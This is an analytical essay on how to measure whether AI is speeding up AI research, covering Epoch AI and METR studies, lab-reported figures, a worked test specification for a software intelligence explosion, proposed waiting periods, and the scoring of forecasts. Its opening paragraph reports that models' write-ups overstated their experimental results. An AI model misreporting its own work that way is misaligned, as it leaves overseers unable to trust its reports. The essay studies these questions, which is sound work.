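Time-horizon tasks have known solutions, while research requires finding new ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated the results.

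Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are evidence of how well they can carry out an idea, not of whether they can come up with one. The experiment covers only one invention, and a single lucky idea could have changed either score. The design is still good because the human method provides a fixed standard. Epoch AI could repeat the experiment for each generation of models, using a new method that those models had not seen.

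In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom on two research questions whose answers nobody had published, so the agents could not have learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Those researchers were well placed to spot mistakes but may have favoured their own approach. Two questions are also too few to estimate a success rate.

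METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that AI can already do much of the engineering in AI research but is much weaker at choosing questions and judging answers. If that lasts, those two tasks will hold back the rest of the research.

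### What the laboratories report

AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company added that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these increases, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

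OpenAI published more detail in a second *Research acceleration* post in November (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day.

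In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these figures to argue that METR's tests greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compares the length of tasks that AI systems finish 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 percent. For the same models, estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's figure is only about 12 minutes.

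An agent can finish nearly half of three-hour tasks but reach 80 percent only on 12-minute ones if its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. In the formula above, b would be about 0.6. Some real tasks may also be impossible for any agent, for example because it lacks access to a file. If 15 percent of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to finish 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam is right that reliability matters for unsupervised research, but using an 80 percent threshold makes the gap look larger than it would at 50 percent.

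Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that AI leads, and put it at 26 percent in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Favaro and Wright (2026) catalogued 378 kinds of research task for the company. This share measures how far automation has spread, not how much faster research moves. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposes that companies report how they divide their computing between uses. Outsiders would need this to tell whether a gain came from better software or more chips.

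### More code than finished software

Code is easy to count, but counting it can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

A discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, suggests why. If researchers spend half their time coding and every experiment needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would let them run only twice as many experiments, which would need only twice as much code. If their code output rises much more than that, some of the extra code must be for experiments they would not previously have considered worth the effort. The additional ideas they test are therefore probably less valuable on average.

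The 30 percent figure is for software releases, not research results, so it does not apply directly to AI laboratories. But it is a reason not to assume that progress rises as much as the amount of code or the number of experiments.

### The doubled pace at Anthropic

Measuring the capability of the resulting models avoids this problem. METR spent several months inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main published measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. *Q3.5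 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

This is the best direct evidence so far that the feedback has become strong. It also surprised forecasters such as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But outsiders cannot check most of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the results from the public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. The size of the speedup also depends on the index's scale.

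Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Capability depends on both software and the computing used for training. If the two had contributed equally and training computing kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Software progress depends on both researchers and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling software progress with the same computing takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the figure at 4 to 9 times, then raises it to about 10 because ideas have become harder to find.

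Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. This seems to confirm the calculation, but the calculated result depends on the weight given to labour in research. With a weight of one third, which Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, the same reasoning gives 8 to 27 times before the final adjustment. Staff reports are also weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such speedups accurately.

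### Varying staff and computing separately

Researchers at the laboratories could settle some of these questions with controlled experiments, such as the trial of different computing budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), whose work Tadepalli describes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also focus on measuring elasticities, or how strongly research responds to a change in one input. An experiment that varies staff and computing separately would measure the elasticity of substitution between them.

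The table shows how much research effort would rise if a company multiplied its research labour but kept its computing the same. It uses the weak-links approach from earlier sections, with equal weights for labour and computing. The top elasticity is one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, and the other was close to zero.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
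| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the staff would barely distinguish the first three cases, because differences between teams could easily hide a gap between 1.47 and 1.33. A hundredfold increase would distinguish them clearly but is impractical with human staff. Cutting a team's computing to a tenth changes the ratio of labour to computing as much as hiring ten times the staff does, and costs far less. After the cut, the team would keep 46, 32, 18 or 10 percent of its research effort, depending on the case (listed in the table's order).

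Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish capability from efficiency, so a company could vary those separately. It could give some teams more copies of their current AI system and give others a better system without changing the number of copies. If only better systems helped, adding more copies of existing ones could not sustain the loop.

Small experiments might still be misleading. A team with little computing power can borrow ideas from better-equipped colleagues, so its results would overstate how well a whole company could manage under the same constraint. The team could also do well for a few months by analysing old experiments, then run out of useful work. The company would therefore have to limit what teams shared and run the experiment until they had no more old experiments to analyse.

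### A self-sustaining loop or a single speedup

Even a large speedup from AI need not sustain itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour raises total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson considers the Anthropic results strong evidence that the first stage works better than expected. They also count against the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any substantial speedup, though computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Some of the recent progress may also have come from reinforcement learning temporarily making advances easier. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

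A fixed method can keep producing better models, so better models alone do not show that the process of improving them has become better. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) stresses this distinction. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews published self-improvement systems and finds that most level off quickly. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops improving after a few rounds. But the reviewed systems are mostly older ones that change a model's instructions or tools, and their limits may not apply to a laboratory that trains a new model in each round.

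The following results would help to separate a self-sustaining loop from a one-time speedup:

| Measurement | Expected from a self-sustaining loop | Expected from a one-time speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress with chips and human staff fixed | The growth rate keeps rising over several generations of AI. | The growth rate rises once, then levels off or falls. |
| Successive AI systems improving the same starting model with the same budget | Each system achieves clearly more than the last. | Later systems achieve little more than the first capable one. |
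| Ten times as many AI researchers with the same computing for experiments | Progress speeds up substantially. | Progress speeds up little. |
| Inventing unseen training methods, as in Epoch AI's test | Models catch up with the human methods and then beat them. | Models stay behind, even as their engineering improves. |

The measurement in the first row is the most direct because it matches the definition of a software intelligence explosion. The others test only parts of the loop, so a good result in one would not show that the loop can sustain itself. For example, each AI system might improve the same starting model more than the previous system did, but the loop would not sustain itself if the difficulty of improving the newest model grew faster than the systems' ability to improve it.

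Large companies are unlikely to stop buying chips and hiring people for a test, so researchers would have to estimate what progress would have been without the added chips and staff. The controlled experiments could supply the numbers for that estimate. Researchers would also need data from several doublings of software efficiency. If AI has cut the doubling time to six months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the first two take 11.4 months in total. If each later doubling takes 10 percent more time, the first two take 12.6 months, a difference that measurement error could hide. After four doublings, the totals are about 21 and 28 months. METR's comparison at Anthropic covers one year of faster progress, which is too short to tell whether the company's doubling times are getting shorter or longer.

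## Writing a complete test and finding its faults

The controlled experiments described above test parts of the feedback loop. To test the whole loop, someone has to write down a complete prediction before the data come in. The table gives an illustrative example. Nobody has adopted it, and other numbers would be just as defensible.

### A worked specification

| Part | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | AI systems do much of the research that makes AI software more efficient, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. |
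| Quantity | The least computing with which any of a company's models can complete 80 percent of a fixed, secret set of AI research tasks. Halving it counts as one doubling of efficiency. |
| Data source | The company's computing logs, which an outside evaluator checks at the end of each year |
| Prediction | The number of doublings in 2029 is at least 2 times the number in 2026 and at least 1.5 times the number in 2027. |
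| Growth law | dA/dt = kA^p, with p about 1.19 |
| Rivals | Exponential growth, growth that levels off, and a one-time speedup |
| Conditions | Each year, human research staff and research chips grow by no more than in 2026, in percentage terms, and by at least half as much. No rule keeps new models out of research for more than 14 days. |
| Deadline | 31 March 2030, when the company publishes the figures for 2029 |
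| Refutation | The 95 percent range for either ratio lies wholly below its threshold. |
| Judges | Supporters name one judge, critics name another, and those two choose a third, all before the first measurement. |

The test measures efficiency, whose growth is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. The 2026 figure is Tadepalli's baseline rate of about 1.3 doublings a year. The baseline year is 2026 rather than 2024 because METR has measured an acceleration at Anthropic, and a prediction that past data already satisfy would not be a test.

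The judges should use staff and chip records to check whether the test's conditions were met before they see the efficiency figures. Otherwise they could declare the test void because they disliked the result. The company also has to agree in advance to publish the yearly figures, because it could otherwise withhold them to avoid helping other developers, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

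### What each growth law predicts

The table shows how many times efficiency would double in each year. The levelling-off curve is a logistic with a ceiling 20 times the level at the end of 2026.

| Growth law | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total growth, 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 9-fold |
| Exponential | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 15-fold |
| Superexponential (p = 1.19) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 70-fold |
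| One-time speedup in 2027 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 220-fold |

The one-time speedup brings the most progress by 2029, but it fails the second part of the prediction because growth is no faster in 2029 than in 2027. But a one-time speedup in 2028 would pass both parts. Only the figures for 2030 could distinguish it from superexponential growth, since efficiency would again double 2.6 times rather than 4.0 times.

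The superexponential curve in the table is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in mid-2032, but the test could not confirm that date because a double exponential whose growth rate rises by 26 percent a year gives almost the same figures for 2027 to 2029.

### When the data leave the answer open

If the evaluator measures efficiency at the end of each year with a standard error of about 16 percent, the number of doublings in a year has a standard error of about 0.3. Measuring 1.3 doublings in 2026 and 2.0 in 2029 would then give a ratio of 1.5, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.9 to 2.6. The test would be inconclusive, because that range includes both 1, the exponential prediction, and 2, the threshold. If the standard error in efficiency were 10 percent, the first threshold alone would refute the hypothesis about nine times in ten when growth was exponential.

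A precise result could also disappoint both sides. A ratio of 1.5, with a range of 1.2 to 1.9, would refute the prediction even though growth had sped up. Supporters could then propose a smaller exponent, but they would need new data to test it.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that the choice of analysis can matter more than measurement error. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives 1.9 as the benchmark estimate behind METR's finding of a doubled pace, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. A complete test therefore has to specify the formula as well as the threshold.

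### A threshold without a measuring rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling risks from its own models, includes a real test that resembles the illustration. As Cotra explains, the policy defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company crosses it when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. The policy took effect in July 2026, before METR's results came out.

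People still disagreed about the result. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Cotra thinks the company has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

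This disagreement arose with the threshold fixed at 2. If the central estimate has to reach 2, then 1.97 and 1.9 both fall short. If 2 only has to lie within the range of uncertainty, METR's estimate passes easily. The policy also needs a fixed way to measure progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had criticised the company for relying on a staff survey whose answers did not clearly correspond to any particular kind of speedup.

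A moved threshold is easier to detect, because anyone can compare the dated versions. Updating a forecast is not itself a fault. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly revises its dates, and readers can score each version separately. One of its milestones is harder to score. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes an "Automated Coder" as an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so anyone scoring the milestone would have to guess what the company would do.

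### A ceiling that looks like a slowdown

Suppose successive models get 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent of a benchmark's questions right. The gains are 30, 15 and 4 percentage points, so progress seems to be slowing. But the share of wrong answers falls from 50 percent to 20, 5 and 1, by factors of 2.5, 4 and 5, so progress also seems to be speeding up. A tester who measured gains in percentage points would reject acceleration only because scores can't exceed 100 percent.

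This fault shows when scores bunch near the maximum and progress slows on that measure but not on others. The problem is growing, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November report describes AI research abilities as "harder to measure". The illustration avoids a maximum score by fixing the success rate at 80 percent and measuring the computing needed to reach it. But a company could make its models look more efficient than they are by training them on the tasks, so the tasks have to be secret.

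### Tests that a rival would also pass

When Anthropic's Claude Mythos model beat the trend on coding benchmarks, some people took it as a sign that AI had begun to speed up AI research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd offers other explanations that one good model cannot rule out. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on one of the indexes. Anthropic could also have made an unusually large, one-time increase in training compute, which would fit with Mythos costing about five times as much to use.

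The later evidence is better. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It also reports that METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now.

The worked specification has the same fault in a less obvious form, because a loop too weak to sustain itself could pass. While people do the research and their numbers grow at a steady rate, efficiency grows at r times that rate, where r is the returns to research. If AI systems take over all the research, and the number of chips grows at the same steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at r/(1 − r) times that rate, provided r is below 1. The switch from people to AI multiplies the growth rate by

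1 / (1 − r).

When r is 0.5, growth exactly doubles and then stays at its new rate. If AI took over gradually between 2027 and 2029, growth could rise every year, and with a somewhat higher r it could pass both parts of the test, even though the loop would still depend on the company buying more chips.

To remedy this, a company could give an isolated group of researchers, kept at a constant size, a fixed number of chips and every new AI system, then measure how much the group improved efficiency each year. This test would be stricter than the illustration because the growth rate of efficiency could rise only if r were above 1.

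### Rules that slow the loop

Supporters of a failed prediction often blame something outside the hypothesis. A rule that slows AI research would be a good excuse in some cases, and such rules are now a real possibility.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under the proposal, as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would at first be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make it much longer. Amodei opposes a general pause.

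The wait would set a minimum generation time. If each round of improvement doubles efficiency, a 90-day wait allows at most about four doublings a year, even if building the next model takes no time. The hyperbola in the illustration predicts 2.6 doublings in 2029, so it could still pass that year. It predicts 4.0 in 2030, which is barely possible, and 8.5 in 2031, which exceeds the limit. If each round brings only half a doubling, the limit is about two doublings a year, and the prediction fails in 2029. That failure would not refute the mechanism, because each AI system could still be better than the last at improving its successor.

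The floor also has a gap, because it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could keep making small improvements without waiting. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research would also continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI takes over research, they found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months. Lifland, using the same group's modelling, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

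These estimates are uncertain, but they limit how much extra time a forecaster can reasonably ask for after a missed deadline. Someone who predicts superintelligence by 2028 could ask for a few more months, but not another decade.

A careful forecaster would write the policy into the prediction before anyone knew the outcome. Without a long wait, the original prediction stands. With a wait of W days, growth should speed up until the company completes nearly 365/W rounds a year, and then stay steady if each round brings the same improvement. With a 90-day wait, this second prediction would fail if growth stopped rising while the company was completing only one round a year, because the wait allows about four.

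The illustration allows for waits of up to 14 days because Anthropic has already promised such a wait. Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers it hopelessly inadequate as a safety measure. The short wait is convenient for a tester because it changes the predicted figures very little.

### Scoring current forecasts

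Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of superintelligence within about a year was about one in three "if we do not slow" (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he meant AI systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling them. This definition is specific enough to recognise an extreme case, but nobody has agreed who would decide a borderline one.

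Ege Erdil, who led the study of the chess engine Stockfish and now works at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. He describes it as a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of computing and packs roughly ten years of progress into six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent.

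Even this careful exchange has two deadlines. Erdil speaks of three years, which end in November 2029, but Patel asks in the introduction about an explosion "before 2029". If one happened in the summer of 2029, Kokotajlo would be right by the first deadline and wrong by the second.

The outcome would also shift a neutral observer's view only modestly. Suppose someone trusts both men equally and takes the probability of an explosion by the deadline as 20 percent for Erdil and 50 percent for Kokotajlo. If no explosion happens by then, the odds shift to 1.6 to 1 in Erdil's favour (0.8 divided by 0.5). If one does, they shift to 2.5 to 1 in Kokotajlo's favour (0.5 divided by 0.2).

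The Forecasting Research Institute has solved the problem of who judges by using a panel of experts, known as LEAP. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked for the chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition of AGI includes outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among experts, the median date, assuming it happens, was 2050. But the question is about what the panel will believe, and panellists could agree too late or change their idea of what counts as AGI. According to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report after an error involving a question of this type.

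Sentinel, another forecasting group, gives a median date of 2039 for AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The forecast applies only if there is no catastrophe and no "government or self-imposed slowdown". On a strict reading, Anthropic's promised 14-day wait is a self-imposed slowdown, so carrying it out could void the forecast. Christiano's condition raises the same question. Both forecasts would be easier to score if they specified how long a delay counts as a slowdown.

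| Forecast | Deadline | Who judges | What it implies about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: one-in-three chance of superintelligence, without a slowdown | November 2027 | Nobody named | Little, since superintelligence by any route would count |
| Erdil: 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity | November 2029 | Nobody named | Computing stays fixed while AI speeds up its own research |
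| Kokotajlo: more than 50% chance of the same | November 2029 | Nobody named | The same as Erdil's |
| LEAP experts: median date of 2050 for AGI | 2100 | A majority of the panel | Nothing |
| Sentinel: median date of 2039 for superintelligence, without a slowdown | None | Nobody named | Nothing |

The easiest forecasts to score are often the least informative about the feedback loop. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. Anyone could check both, but neither requires AI to improve itself. Shorter-term forecasts also give forecasters a track record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* ranks people on their forecasts for that year, and Cotra came third. But a good score over one year is weak evidence about who is right about an explosion, which may depend on conditions that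 did not exist in 2025.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the mechanism itself, so they have the most to gain from a complete specification, but the one in this section would not settle their dispute. Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the usual pace, or 26 doublings of efficiency a year if the usual pace is 1.3 doublings a year. The illustration requires only 2.6 doublings in 2029, and its hyperbola does not reach 26 a year until the spring of 2032. Erdil could therefore accept a pass in 2029 and still doubt that the loop would continue for many orders of magnitude. In a better test, both would predict the growth of efficiency on fixed chips in 2027 and 2028, and the test would use the measure on which their predictions differ most.
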